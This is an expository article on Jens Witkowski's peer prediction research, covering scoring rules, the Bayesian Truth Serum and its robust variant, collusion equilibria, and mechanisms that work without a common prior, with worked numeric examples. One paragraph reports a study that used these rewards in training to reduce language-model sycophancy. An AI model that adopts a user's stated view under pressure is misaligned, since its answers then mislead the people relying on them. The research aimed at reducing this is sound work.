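# Jens Witkowski's work on robust peer prediction mechanisms

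## How answers that cannot be checked were rewarded before 2012

Peer prediction mechanisms are payment rules for collecting honest answers that nobody can check. A typical case is a buyer's rating of a digital camera on a shopping site. Only the buyer knows whether the camera satisfied her, and no later event will reveal it. Writing the rating takes her time and helps only other shoppers, so she may not bother. She may also lie because a seller pays her for praise or because she fears retaliation. On eBay before 2008, sellers apparently tended to wait for the buyer's rating and, if it was bad, give the buyer a bad rating in return. Peer prediction tries to give people a reason to answer, and to answer honestly, by paying each person according to how her answer relates to the answers of others.

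Jens Witkowski, a computer scientist, completed a doctorate on the subject at Freiburg in 2014. According to the Frankfurt School's profile, *Jens Witkowski*, he was a fellow at Harvard from 2010 to 2014, where he worked with David Parkes. He came to the problem from online reputation systems. *Eliciting Honest Reputation Feedback in a Markov Setting* (2009) dealt with services whose quality changes over time, such as the download speed of a file server. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2010) dealt with auction sites where sellers are tempted to cheat. According to his Freiburg list, *Publications*, the doctoral plans he presented at two conferences in 2011 were still about trust in online systems.

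### Signals, beliefs and scoring rules

In this literature, a person's private experience or opinion is called her signal. Here it is either high (she is satisfied) or low (she is not). Her prior is the probabilities she holds before she learns her signal, and her posterior is the probabilities she holds afterwards. The posterior that matters most for peer prediction is the probability she gives to another person's signal being high. This probability is written p(h) if her own signal was high and p(l) if it was low.

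Witkowski and Parkes, in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2012), use an example with small numbers. A product is good with probability 0.7 and bad with probability 0.3. A buyer is satisfied with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad. Before trying it, then, she expects a high signal with probability

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

Now suppose she tries it and likes it. By Bayes' rule the probability that the product is good rises from 0.7 to 0.56/0.59, or about 0.949. Another buyer gets the same product, so her probability that this other buyer is satisfied rises too:

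p(h) = 0.949 × 0.8 + 0.051 × 0.1 = 0.764.

If she dislikes it, the probability that the product is good falls to 0.14/0.41, about 0.341, and the same calculation gives p(l) = 0.339. Her own experience changes her forecast of another person's experience, and the payments rely on this change.

To exploit it one needs a way of paying for a stated probability that makes honesty worthwhile, and the obvious way fails. Let y be the probability a forecaster states, and pay her y if the event happens and 1 − y if it does not. In *Proper Scoring Rules & Peer Prediction*, a lecture of 2015, Witkowski works this out for a forecaster who believes 0.6. Her expected pay is 0.4 + 0.2y, so she does best to state 1. A scoring rule is strictly proper if her expected pay is highest only when she states what she believes. The quadratic rule has this property. It pays 2y − y² if the event happens and 1 − y² if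 it does not, so that a forecaster whose true belief is p expects

p(2y − y²) + (1 − p)(1 − y²) = 1 − p + 2py − y².

If a forecaster states her true belief, y = p, her expected score is 1 − p + p². Stating any other y lowers it by p² − 2py + y², which equals (p − y)², the square of the distance between her statement and her belief. So if she can choose only from a short menu of probabilities, she will pick the one nearest to her belief. Witkowski and Parkes later built on this property, which not every strictly proper rule has. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability stated for what happened, lacks it.

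### Classical peer prediction

Scoring rules need an event that somebody can observe, and here there is none. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser used another buyer's report instead. They first set out the idea in a 2002 Harvard working paper and named it the "peer-prediction method" in the 2005 journal version, *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. With two signals, the method works as follows.

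1. Each buyer reports high or low, and nothing else.
2. For each buyer the site picks another buyer as her peer.
3. The site replaces her report with the posterior that belongs to it, which is 0.764 for high and 0.339 for low in the example.
4. It pays her by a strictly proper scoring rule, as if she had stated that probability herself and the peer's report were the event.

A buyer who has a high signal and expects her peer to be honest believes with probability 0.764 that the peer will report high. If she reports high, the site enters this number on her behalf, and her expected reward under the quadratic rule is 1 − 0.764 + 0.764² = 0.820. If she reports low, the site enters 0.339, which lowers her expected reward by (0.764 − 0.339)², or about 0.181, to 0.639. After a low signal, she expects 0.776 from honesty and 0.595 from lying, so the difference is the same. She doesn't need to do the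 Bayesian arithmetic herself, but she must trust that the site has done it correctly.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no buyer can raise her expected pay by changing only her own behaviour. The mechanism is strictly incentive compatible because a buyer lowers her expected pay by lying when the others are honest. This argument does not apply if she expects the others to lie, and coordinated false reports can also be equilibria.

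Paying people for agreeing with a peer can reward lying when their experience is a minority one. It would work in the camera example, since a satisfied buyer thinks a peer is more likely than not to be satisfied, and a disappointed buyer thinks the reverse. Witkowski's lecture gives the example of a hotel that is good with probability 0.3, where a guest has a good stay with probability 0.6 if the hotel is good and 0.1 if it is bad. After a good stay, a guest still thinks the next guest has only a 0.46 chance of having one. If she is offered $2 for agreement, she expects $0.92 from telling the truth and $1.08 from lying. Classical peer prediction instead rewards her for making a forecast about the next guest more accurate. It turns a high report into a forecast of 0.46 and a low one into 0.18, so her expected score is higher by 0.28², or about 0.078, if she tells the truth.

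The gaps are small, but the site can multiply all payments by any positive constant without changing the incentives, and Miller and colleagues use this to pay for effort. A camera buyer who never opens the box still believes there is a 0.59 chance that another buyer will report high. The rule would score her on a probability of 0.764 if she reported high, which is closer to 0.59 than the probability for a low report, so she would report high and expect a payment of 0.728. A buyer who tries the camera and reports honestly expects 0.802, averaged over both signals, which is 0.074 more. If trying and rating the camera costs her the equivalent of one dollar, the payments have to be about 13.5 times as large as under the unscaled quadratic rule. The same scaling can outweigh an outside reward for lying if the site has some idea how large that reward is.

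This works only if one buyer's signal is informative about another's. It nearly always is for buyers of the same camera, but it may not be at an auction site, where what arrives in the post depends on the effort the seller chose for that sale. If buyers already know the seller's strategy, they learn nothing about the next parcel from a bad one, and Witkowski showed in the paper on auction sites that payments of this kind then cannot elicit truthful feedback. He restored truthful feedback by assuming that buyers assign some small probability to the seller being of a type that always cooperates. Each parcel is then evidence about the seller's type, and therefore about the next parcel.

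### Why the site must know the prior

The third step above depends on a strong unstated assumption that all buyers share a common prior and that the operator of the mechanism knows it. To turn "high" into 0.764, the site needs the 0.7, the 0.8 and the 0.1, and every buyer must use the same three numbers.

If the site's prior is wrong, a buyer can earn more by lying. Suppose buyers think the camera is good with probability 0.7, while the site uses 0.1 and is right about everything else. After a high report, the site predicts that another buyer will report high with probability 0.429, and after a low report, 0.117. A disappointed buyer puts that probability at 0.339, which is much closer to 0.429. She expects to earn 0.727 by reporting low and 0.768 by reporting high, so she praises a camera she dislikes. A smaller error can be harmless, because she still earns more by being honest as long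 as the prediction from her honest report is the closer one to her belief, but the site cannot tell how large its error is.

If the site skipped the conversion and asked buyers for their posteriors directly, it would not know their signals, and it needs each buyer's signal to score another buyer's posterior. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), point out that a stated belief of 0.34 fits a low signal in the running example, but fits equally well a high signal for a buyer whose prior probability that the product was good was only about 0.06.

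Miller and colleagues were aware of the difficulty and proposed estimating the prior from past ratings. A site could sort its old products into, say, nine types, from those that satisfied a tenth of their raters to those that satisfied nine tenths, and count the products of each type. Witkowski and Parkes object that this works only if the past raters were honest without payment, in which case the site had no need of a mechanism. If they were dishonest, the counts are wrong and so is the prior. This is a good objection when a site has only its own past ratings, but a weaker one when the operator can pay people it trusts for a batch of evaluations. Such evaluations are expensive and have to be repeated for each new kind of product. In 2012 Witkowski and Parkes knew of no practical use of classical peer prediction, and they thought its common knowledge assumptions were the most serious obstacle.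 One of these is that all buyers share the same prior, which looks doubtful in itself.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), published in *Science* in 2004, does not require the operator to know the prior, though participants must still share one. Each participant gives a signal report (high or low) and a belief report y, her estimate of the share of high signals in the population. The belief report replaces the operator's knowledge of the prior.

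For the signal report BTS rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", that is, more common than people collectively predicted. Let x̄ be the share of high reports. Let ȳ be the geometric mean of everyone's stated probabilities for high, and ȳ′ the geometric mean of their stated probabilities for low. The signal report then earns

ln(x̄ / ȳ) for high, or ln((1 − x̄) / ȳ′) for low.

The belief report earns

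x̄ ln(y / x̄) + (1 − x̄) ln((1 − y) / (1 − x̄)),

which is zero if y matches the share exactly and negative otherwise. In a finite group one computes both parts once for each other participant, leaving that participant and the person being scored out of the averages, and adds up the results. The share also gets a small correction: it is the number of high reports among those who remain, plus one, divided by the size n of the whole group. Without the correction it could be 0 or 1, and the logarithms would fail.

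BTS favours the truth because respondents expect their true answer to be more common than people predict. Consider the satisfied camera buyer again, now among very many honest participants. She expects 76.4 per cent of them to report high, but she knows that those with a low signal will predict only 33.9 per cent, which pulls the average prediction down. The geometric mean of the predictions is 0.631 for high and 0.301 for low. She therefore expects to earn ln(0.764/0.631) = 0.191 for reporting high and ln(0.236/0.301) = −0.243 for reporting low. The argument does not depend on being in the majority. People who know that Chicago is not the capital of Illinois tend to believe that most others get it wrong, yet BTS can still reward their answer if it turns out to be more common than the average prediction.

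Witkowski and Parkes calculated those two figures using the expected share, 0.764, in place of the actual share, which in a very large population will be close to 0.8 if the camera is good and 0.1 if it is bad. Weighting these two cases by the buyer's beliefs, and counting the belief report as well, gives 0.077 for the truth and −0.385 for the lie, so the truth still scores higher, by a slightly wider margin.

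With three participants, the incentive to be honest disappears. Each comparison leaves out the buyer and one other person, so the one remaining participant supplies both the "share" and the "average prediction". If this person had a high signal, the corrected share is (1 + 1)/3, or 0.667, while the prediction is 0.764, so high looks less common than predicted even though the only person counted reported it. If the person had a low signal, the share is 0.333 and the prediction 0.339, which are nearly equal. The satisfied buyer therefore expects to lose 0.108 per comparison by reporting high and to gain 0.266 by reporting low. She also loses 0.117 per comparison on her belief report, whichever signal she reports. Over the two comparisons that a group of three allows, she should expect to owe 0.450 if she is honest and to earn 0.298 if she lies.

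Prelec's theorem covers very large populations, and he remarks that it also holds for sufficiently large finite ones, though the size needed depends on the prior. By the same arithmetic, the satisfied camera buyer still does slightly better by lying when there are five participants, but better by telling the truth when there are six. In the hotel example from Witkowski's lecture, the disappointed guest does better by lying unless there are at least ten participants. An operator who does not know the prior cannot tell whether eight reviewers are enough. One who knew it could work out the threshold, but could also use classical peer prediction and would not need BTS. Witkowski and Parkes complain that several earlier discussions of BTS omitted the condition that the population be large enough.

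BTS has another weakness, which adding participants does not fix. A participant who is quite certain, or careless, may state a probability of 0 or 1. The formula that scores her belief report then contains the logarithm of zero, and her score becomes negative infinity. A single prediction of 0 also affects other people's scores, because it makes the geometric mean of the predictions zero, and ln(x̄/ȳ) then has no finite value for others who reported high.

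## The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for three or more people

Witkowski and Parkes presented the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum (RBTS), a version of BTS that works with as few as three participants, at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2012. It collects the same two reports as BTS but takes no averages. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara have each bought the camera. The site scores Anna as follows.

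1. It takes Ben's belief report y and computes δ = min(y, 1 − y), the distance from y to the nearer end of the probability scale.
2. If Anna reported high, it raises y by δ. If she reported low, it lowers y by δ.
3. It scores the result by the quadratic rule against Clara's signal report, as if Anna had stated this probability herself.
4. It adds a quadratic score for Anna's own belief report, again with Clara's signal report as the event.

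Witkowski and Parkes call the adjusted probability a "shadow" belief and the technique shadowing. The site scores Ben the same way, using Clara's belief report and Anna's signal report. It scores Clara using Anna's belief report and Ben's signal report. In a larger group, everyone's score depends on the next two people in the list.

Suppose Anna and Clara liked the camera, Ben did not, and all three are honest. Ben's belief report is 0.339. Anna's high report raises this to a shadow belief of 0.678, which scores 0.896 because Clara reports high. Anna's own belief report of 0.764 scores 0.944, so her total is 1.84. Before she knows what the others experienced, she expects the shadow belief to score 0.79 if she tells the truth and 0.664 if she lies. If she had disliked the camera, she would expect it to score 0.804 if she told the truth and 0.623 if she lied.

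### Why honesty pays

The quadratic rule that scores Anna's belief report is strictly proper, and the report affects no other part of her pay, so she should state what she believes.

The signal report is easier to analyze if we imagine that Anna knows Ben's signal as well as her own. The table gives the shadow beliefs she can choose between and the probability she would assign, given both signals, to Clara's signal being high.

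| Ben's signal | Ben's belief report | Shadow if Anna reports low | Shadow if Anna reports high | Anna's belief if her signal is low | Anna's belief if her signal is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.764 | 0.528 | 1 | 0.664 | 0.795 |
| Low | 0.339 | 0 | 0.678 | 0.172 | 0.664 |

In both rows Ben's belief lies between the two beliefs that Anna could hold. Ben does not know Anna's signal, so his forecast is always a weighted average of the two forecasts he would make if he did. If he liked the camera, for example, his forecast is 0.764 × 0.795 + 0.236 × 0.664 = 0.764. The two forecasts differ, so their average lies strictly between them. The higher one always belongs to the high signal, because a high signal makes it more likely that the camera is of a type that satisfies more buyers. Applying this to Anna's beliefs requires the common prior, since only then would she and Ben draw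 the same conclusion from the same pair of signals.

The two shadow beliefs lie at equal distances above and below Ben's report. If Anna's belief is above his, the upper one is therefore nearer to it, and the quadratic rule rewards the nearer one. One can also subtract the two scores directly. If Anna's belief is p, reporting high instead of low changes her expected score by

4δ(p − y),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than y. Anna doesn't in fact know Ben's signal, but she has no need to, because the truth is the better report whichever signal he had. Most of her incentive comes from the possibility that he disagreed with her. Of the 0.126 she gains by reporting a high signal truthfully, 0.104 comes from the case in which Ben disliked the camera.

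The proof holds for any group of three or more people and needs only weak assumptions about the prior. There must be at least two possible types of product that differ in how often they satisfy buyers, and every type must satisfy some buyers but not all.

The logarithmic rule would not work here. One of the two shadow beliefs is always 0 or 1, and the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecast of 1 if the event does not happen. If Anna and Ben both liked the camera, Anna would risk this penalty by telling the truth, since there would still be a 0.205 chance of a low report from Clara. A smaller step would avoid the infinite penalty, but Anna could still gain by misreporting. Suppose Ben states 0.10 and the step is 0.09, so that the shadow beliefs are 0.01 and 0.19. If Anna has a low signal and believes 0.09, the lower shadow belief is nearer to her own, but its expected score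 under the logarithmic rule is −0.424, against −0.341 for the upper one, so she would do better to report high.

Each half of the RBTS score lies between 0 and 1, so nobody owes money and a group of n people costs at most 2n before scaling. An operator can therefore choose a multiplier that keeps payments within a fixed budget. A careless belief report of 0 or 1 can make BTS scores infinite. It does less harm in RBTS, but it makes δ zero, so the person whose shadow belief depends on it earns the same whichever signal she reports. RBTS also suits polls that publish results as they go, because the operator can score people in threes as they arrive and release their reports immediately. Under BTS, the operator has to withhold all reports until the poll closes.

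### Coordinated false reports

All this assumes that Ben and Clara are honest. In classical peer prediction with the quadratic rule, if every camera buyer reports high regardless of her experience, each earns 0.944, while honest buyers earn 0.802 on average. No buyer can gain by reporting low when the others report high, because she would earn only 0.563. Even if every buyer always reports low, each earns 0.885, which is still more than honest buyers earn. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium of classical peer prediction.

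RBTS has the same problem. If everyone reports high and predicts that 100 per cent will report high, everyone earns 2, the most the mechanism can pay, while honest camera buyers average 1.598. This equilibrium is weak, because Anna would neither gain nor lose by reporting low. Ben's belief report is 1, so δ is zero and she would still earn 2.

Witkowski and Parkes offer a partial remedy for collusion in groups of four or more. The operator fixes a total budget, excludes one person at random, runs RBTS on the others and gives the excluded person whatever is left. Nobody may know in advance who will be excluded. With four camera buyers and a budget of 6, the average pay is 1.5 whether they are honest or all report high, so colluding doesn't increase the group's total pay. They could still benefit from colluding if trying the camera takes effort, because they could skip it and be paid the same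 total.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that a mechanism that doesn't know the prior cannot make honesty pay strictly more than every other equilibrium. Suppose a second camera has all the probabilities of satisfaction and dissatisfaction exchanged. If buyers of the first camera all swap "high" and "low" in their reports, their reports will have the same frequencies as those of honest buyers of the second. The site can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to pay them the same. If honesty paid more than swapping for the first camera, swapping would therefore pay more than honesty for the second. In RBTS, honesty and swapping always pay the same.

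But swapping labels takes a great deal of coordination, and Kong and Schoenebeck think it unnatural. Their Disagreement Mechanism is meant to deter more plausible kinds of collusion. It pays each person for agreement but makes the group's total pay depend on how much people with different signals disagree. Colluders who all say the same thing raise their individual scores but lower the total. Among equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy, honesty pays strictly more than any other except a swap of labels, provided no two signals are duplicates of each other.

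Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), tested whether people find such equilibria in practice, using workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They used a mechanism by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that generalises classical peer prediction, rather than RBTS, because its payments fit into a small table. In the experiment's story, children receive a sweet from one of two equally likely houses. One house gives M&M's with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.7, and both otherwise give gummy bears. Each player saw her own sweet, claimed to have one kind or the other, and received a payment that depended on the other players' claims. The instructions made clear that any claim was acceptable. Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of past claims, but could not talk. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games.

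In the first version, honesty paid 0.91 on average and unanimous claims of M&M's paid 1.50. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8 to about 46 per cent, and at most 5 per cent ended in honesty. Paying 1.50 for unanimous claims of either sweet did not help, and 36 per cent of the games settled on gummy bears, the more common sweet. Gao and colleagues then tried two payment tables for groups of four. One gave players a reason to break any unanimous agreement, and the other paid 0.15 for unanimity and 0.50 for honesty. Unanimous lying almost disappeared, but no game in either version settled on honesty. Two thirds of the players who instead received a flat 0.90 per round were honest in every round.

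These results are bad for peer prediction, but they are less conclusive than they look. Gao and colleagues point out that people need payment least when honesty takes no more effort than lying, as was the case here, and that playing repeatedly in a fixed group creates further equilibria. The players on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the payment rule was not the only difference between the groups. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, contrast this experiment with another from 2014, by Faltings and colleagues, in which workers did not seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that the larger number of possible answers made coordination harder. If they are right, RBTS may be more prone to such coordination, because it offers only two answers.

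### More than two signals

Witkowski and Parkes considered the restriction to two signals the main limitation of RBTS. They defended it by arguing that many applications need only two, and that reporting beliefs becomes laborious when people have to give a probability for every option. Within a year, Radanovic and Faltings (2013) extended the mechanism to any number of signals in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* and kept its guarantee for small groups.

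The extension requires an additional assumption, that receiving a signal makes a person expect it from others at least as strongly as receiving any other signal would. This always holds with two signals but can fail with three. Suppose half of all hotels give good, middling and bad stays with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other half with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After a middling stay, a guest estimates a 0.357 chance that the next guest will also have a middling stay. After a good stay, she would estimate that chance at 0.383, because she would be fairly sure that the hotel is of the better kind.

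Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, avoid the assumption by adding a second round. Everyone first reports a signal, then sees one other participant's report and forecasts the reports of the rest. Anna is scored on her own forecast and on that of Ben, who saw her report, so she wants his forecast to be accurate and has reason to tell the truth. Ben updates his forecast himself, whereas in RBTS the operator adjusts it by a mechanical step. The mechanism works for three or more people and any number of signals, under a condition only slightly stronger than the minimum any mechanism needs. But people must either answer in two stages or state a separate forecast for each report they might see. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that a building block of their own mechanism, which Radanovic and Faltings found independently, collects both reports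 at once and does not need the 2013 assumption.

Another difficulty arises when people can give only two answers but have finer impressions, as when a teacher asks students to mark each other's essays as high or low. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, model an impression as the essay's quality plus the grader's own error, both drawn from bell curves. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and the teacher wants "high" for impressions above 1, roughly the top 24 per cent. A grader whose impression is exactly 1 thinks another grader has a 0.34 chance of reporting high, but expects other graders' predictions to average only 0.29. RBTS rewards a high report when high reports are more common than the other grader predicted, so she reports high, and so do graders slightly below the threshold. The threshold graders actually use then falls until half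 of all reports are high.

Frongillo and colleagues study a version of RBTS with a fixed step in place of δ. In their bell-curve model, this halfway point is the only stable threshold, and the teacher cannot choose another. The same drift has an advantage, because it also pulls graders back from reporting high for nearly everything, which simple payment for agreement pushes them towards.

### Recent uses

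RBTS can reward effort as well as honesty. If the others are honest, a camera buyer who never opens the box expects 1.480, while one who tries the camera and reports truthfully expects 1.598. Lyon, Lev and Mattei (2026), in *PeerBTS*, use this for peer selection, in which the applicants for a prize or a conference slot review one another. In existing methods, a reviewer's marks have no effect on whether she wins, so she can't improve her chances by marking down her rivals, but she also gains nothing by reading the proposals carefully. Lyon and colleagues prove that no method that treats reviewers alike can reward both honesty and effort if it collects only reviews.

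Under PeerBTS, each reviewer therefore also predicts what share of the other reviewers will approve a proposal. An existing selection method fills most of the places, and a lottery that favours reviewers with higher RBTS scores fills the rest. Honest reviewing is an equilibrium if every proposal has at least three reviewers. One applicant can win both ways, so the method sometimes fills fewer places than planned. In simulations with near-optimal settings, the lottery share of accurate forecasters was about 0.2 higher than that of poor ones, which Lyon and colleagues count as roughly 20 per cent more reward. The more places the lottery filled, the fewer of the best applicants won, so they advise keeping the lottery small.

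They also tested the forecasting part at a workshop with 53 submissions and 60 reviewers. Each reviewer looked briefly at six papers and predicted their average final scores, with a mean error of 0.69 on a five-point scale. Nobody's selection depended on these forecasts, so the pilot shows that reviewers can predict one another but not that rewards would make them read more carefully. Lyon and colleagues concede that their lottery encourages people to follow the majority, but argue that even this takes effort. That effort may be very small, because reviewers who expect one another to go by the authors' reputations can forecast approvals well without reading anything.

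Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried using RBTS to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to adopt the user's stated view, but it made it worse. They had a small model answer each true-or-false question 64 times, with a forecast of how the 64 answers would divide, and used the resulting scores as the reward in training. With BTS scores, the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure from the user fell from 23 to 4 per cent. With RBTS scores it rose by 11 percentage points, and with the fixed-budget version it hardly changed.

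Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that BTS succeeded because it rewards rarer answers more, while RBTS rewards matching a peer. The shadowing formula partly supports this. If Clara reports high, Anna gains 4δ(1 − y) by reporting high instead of low. This gain is 1 when Ben's forecast is 0.5 but only 0.36 when it is 0.1, because δ shrinks with the forecast. An unexpected match can therefore earn less than an expected one, whereas in BTS the reward grows without limit as the predicted share falls. However, Mytsyk and colleagues ran each version only once. RBTS scores are also much noisier, as they note, because each depends on two other answers instead of all 64, and this noise alone could explain why RBTS failed.

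## Rewarding honesty when people hold different prior beliefs

Under RBTS, the operator does not need to know the prior, but buyers must still share one. Witkowski and Parkes's proof requires Ben's belief report to lie between the two beliefs that Anna could hold if she knew his signal. If Ben liked the camera, these beliefs are 0.664 and 0.795, and with a common prior he states 0.764. Suppose instead that Ben loves the brand and states 0.9. This is 0.1 from the top of the scale, so Anna's shadow belief is 1 if she reports high and 0.8 if she reports low. If she liked the camera too, her own belief is 0.795. Because this is almost equal to 0.8, she expects to earn 0.042 more by reporting low.

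Anna answers without seeing Ben's report, so this case alone need not make her lie. If she thinks Ben would have stated 0.339 after a bad experience, her gain from honesty in that case outweighs her loss in this one. But she can have a reason to lie when she expects him to be optimistic either way. Suppose he would state 0.9 after a good experience and 0.85 after a bad one. Both numbers are higher than any belief Anna could hold, so she does better by reporting a low signal whatever her experience was. If she truthfully reported a high signal, she would expect to lose 0.058.

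At a conference on electronic commerce in June 2012, Witkowski and Parkes presented mechanisms for buyers who each have their own private prior. Most of the difficulty comes from the priors being private. If the site knew each buyer's prior, it could use that prior to convert her rating into a prediction of another buyer's rating, and classical peer prediction would still work. Jurca and Faltings had already made classical peer prediction tolerate small departures from a prior known to the site, though this required a larger budget. The 2012 mechanisms allow priors to differ by any amount.

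### Asking before and after

A stated posterior of 0.34 does not reveal a buyer's signal unless one also knows her prior. The disappointed camera buyer's belief falls to 0.34 from 0.59, but a pessimist's belief rises to 0.34 from 0.14 after a good experience.

Miller and colleagues had suggested asking each buyer for her probability for each type of product, her probability of satisfaction with each type, and her signal. That requires three probabilities and a signal with two types, and five and a signal with three. Witkowski and Parkes found a worse problem than the length of the form, which is that a disappointed buyer who reports everything at once can claim to be the pessimist who had a good experience. The site then computes the same posterior of 0.34 and pays her as if she had been honest. She can't do this if she has to state her prior before the camera arrives, because she does not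 yet know which prior would suit her.

Witkowski and Parkes call this condition temporal separation. The operator must be able to collect one report before a person receives her signal and another afterwards. A travel site can ask a guest for her opinion when she books and again after her stay. A conference can ask a reviewer after she has seen a paper's title and abstract, and again after she has had access to the full paper.

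Their basic mechanism uses this as follows.

1. When Anna orders the camera, the site asks her how likely another buyer is to be satisfied.
2. The camera arrives and Anna tries it.
3. The site asks her the same question again, and her answer must differ from the first.
4. If her answer went up, the site records a high signal for her. If it went down, the site records a low one.
5. The site scores both answers by a strictly proper rule against the signal it has recorded for another buyer, Clara, and pays Anna the sum.

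Anna's answers don't influence what the site records for Clara, and what it records for Anna affects only other people's pay. She therefore faces two separate forecasting questions and does best to answer both truthfully. Her honest answers also reveal her signal, because a good experience always raises her forecast and a bad one always lowers it. The mechanism works with as few as two buyers. It needs the same weak assumptions as RBTS, but each buyer's own prior must satisfy them, and the priors can differ.

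The usual definition of equilibrium in this literature assumes a common prior, so Witkowski and Parkes replace it with an ex post subjective equilibrium. It is subjective because each person judges her expected pay by her own beliefs. It is ex post because her best reply stays the same whatever priors the others have, so she doesn't need to form beliefs about those priors. Anna must still believe that Clara will be honest, so this equilibrium is weaker than a guarantee that honesty is best whatever others do.

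In the worked example, a disappointed buyer states 0.59 before and 0.34 after, and her peer was happy with the camera. Witkowski and Parkes give her payment as 1.54, which is a slip. That figure is 2 − 0.59² − 0.34², the amount that the quadratic rule pays when the peer was disappointed as well. With a satisfied peer the payment is

(2 × 0.59 − 0.59²) + (2 × 0.34 − 0.34²) = 0.832 + 0.564 = 1.40.

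Witkowski and Parkes had already printed the same wrong figure in *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs*, the 2011 workshop paper that introduced the mechanism. The proof does not depend on the figure.

The operator can't use the logarithmic rule here without risking that a buyer will owe money. In classical peer prediction, the operator knows every posterior that can occur, so it can add a constant large enough to make all payments positive. With private priors, a buyer's forecast can be as close to zero as she likes, so no constant is large enough. Payments under the quadratic rule are never negative. To make the questions less intimidating, Witkowski and Parkes suggest a scale from 0 to 10 points, on which the disappointed buyer would first give 5.9 points and later 3.4.

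### Replacing the second forecast with a rating

A site that wants ratings would rather ask for a rating than for a second forecast. RBTS gets the missing forecast by shadowing, which moves Ben's belief report up or down according to Anna's signal report. Without a common prior, Ben's belief can't serve as the starting point, so Witkowski and Parkes move Anna's own belief instead. She states a probability y before the camera arrives and reports high or low afterwards. The site scores y, then scores y + δ if she reported high or y − δ if she reported low, where δ is now a fixed number that the operator chooses.

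But y now affects her pay twice, and this gives her a reason to misstate it. Take δ = 0.2 and a buyer whose prior forecast is p = 0.59. If she states 0.59 and then reports her signal honestly, the adjusted value will be 0.79 with probability 0.59 and 0.39 with probability 0.41. On average that is 0.626, which is too high. To correct the second score she would want to state 0.554, while the first score is best at 0.59. The best compromise lies halfway, at 0.572, or in general at

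p + δ(1 − 2p)/2.

Anyone with a forecast above one half shades it downwards, and anyone below one half shades it upwards.

This formula contains only p and δ. The operator chose δ, and the buyer can state p, so the site can do the shading itself. It asks for her forecast, replaces 0.59 with 0.572, and continues as before. The buyer then has no reason to shade, since the site has already made the change she would have wanted. Economists call this device the revelation principle, and Witkowski and Parkes call the result the shadow mechanism.

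They also found that the first of the two scores is unnecessary. In the compact version, Anna states her forecast y before the camera arrives and reports x afterwards, where x is 1 for high and 0 for low. The site applies the quadratic rule once, to the value

(1 − 2δ)y + 2δx.

This value is a weighted average of her forecast and her rating. With δ = 0.2, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If she is disappointed, the value is 0.6 × 0.59 = 0.354, and she earns 0.583 if Clara reports high or 0.875 if Clara reports low. If she is satisfied, the value is 0.354 + 0.4 = 0.754. Both values are close to her true posteriors of 0.339 and 0.764, which the site never asked her to report. For any δ up to one half, the value and the payment both stay between 0 and 1.

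### How large the step may be

The step cannot be too large, or a buyer does better by ignoring her experience. To see where the limit lies, let D be the difference p(h) − p(l), which measures how much her own signal changes her forecast of another buyer's. Averaged over both signals her posterior must equal her prior, so

p(h) = p + (1 − p)D and p(l) = p − pD.

If she is honest, the site scores p + (1 − p)2δ after a high signal and p − p2δ after a low one. The two pairs have the same form, with 2δ in place of D. The quadratic rule costs her the square of the distance between the scored value and her belief, so honesty costs her on average

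p(1 − p)² (D − 2δ)² + (1 − p)p² (D − 2δ)² = p(1 − p)(D − 2δ)².

She could instead decide on a rating in advance and choose y to suit it. Her best choice of y then makes the scored value equal her prior p every time, for a loss of p(1 − p)D². Honesty gives a smaller loss if D − 2δ is closer to zero than D is, which is the case when δ lies between zero and D. The ideal step δ is D/2, because the site then scores exactly her posteriors.

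For the camera buyer, D is 0.425, so a step of 0.2 is nearly ideal. She expects a score of 0.802 if she reports honestly and at most 0.758 if she fixes her rating in advance. Her limit is also 0.758 if she never opens the box, so trying the camera raises her best expected score by 0.044 before scaling.

Witkowski and Parkes state, without a full proof, that honesty is strictly best when δ is at most D. This can fail when δ equals D. The hotel guest from Witkowski's lecture has a prior forecast of 0.25 and posteriors of 0.46 and 0.18, so D is 0.28. If the site sets δ to 0.28, her forecast has a weight of 0.44. She can state 0.568 when she books and report a bad stay whatever happens. The scored value is then always 0.44 × 0.568 = 0.25, and her expected score is 0.8125, the same as if she were honest. The camera buyer cannot do this at δ = D, because she would have to state a probability below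 0 or above 1. An operator who does not know people's priors should keep δ strictly below D.

So the site still has to know something about its buyers' beliefs, a number that D exceeds for all of them. Ben, who would state 0.9 after a good experience and 0.85 after a bad one, has a D of only 0.05 and a prior forecast of 0.895. With δ at 0.2, he would do better to state 0.825 and then report high whatever his experience, which makes the scored value 0.895 each time. To keep him honest, the site has to set δ below 0.05. Setting it to 0.04 reduces the camera buyer's reward for honesty from 0.044 to 0.015, so the site would have to pay about three times as much to give her the same incentive.

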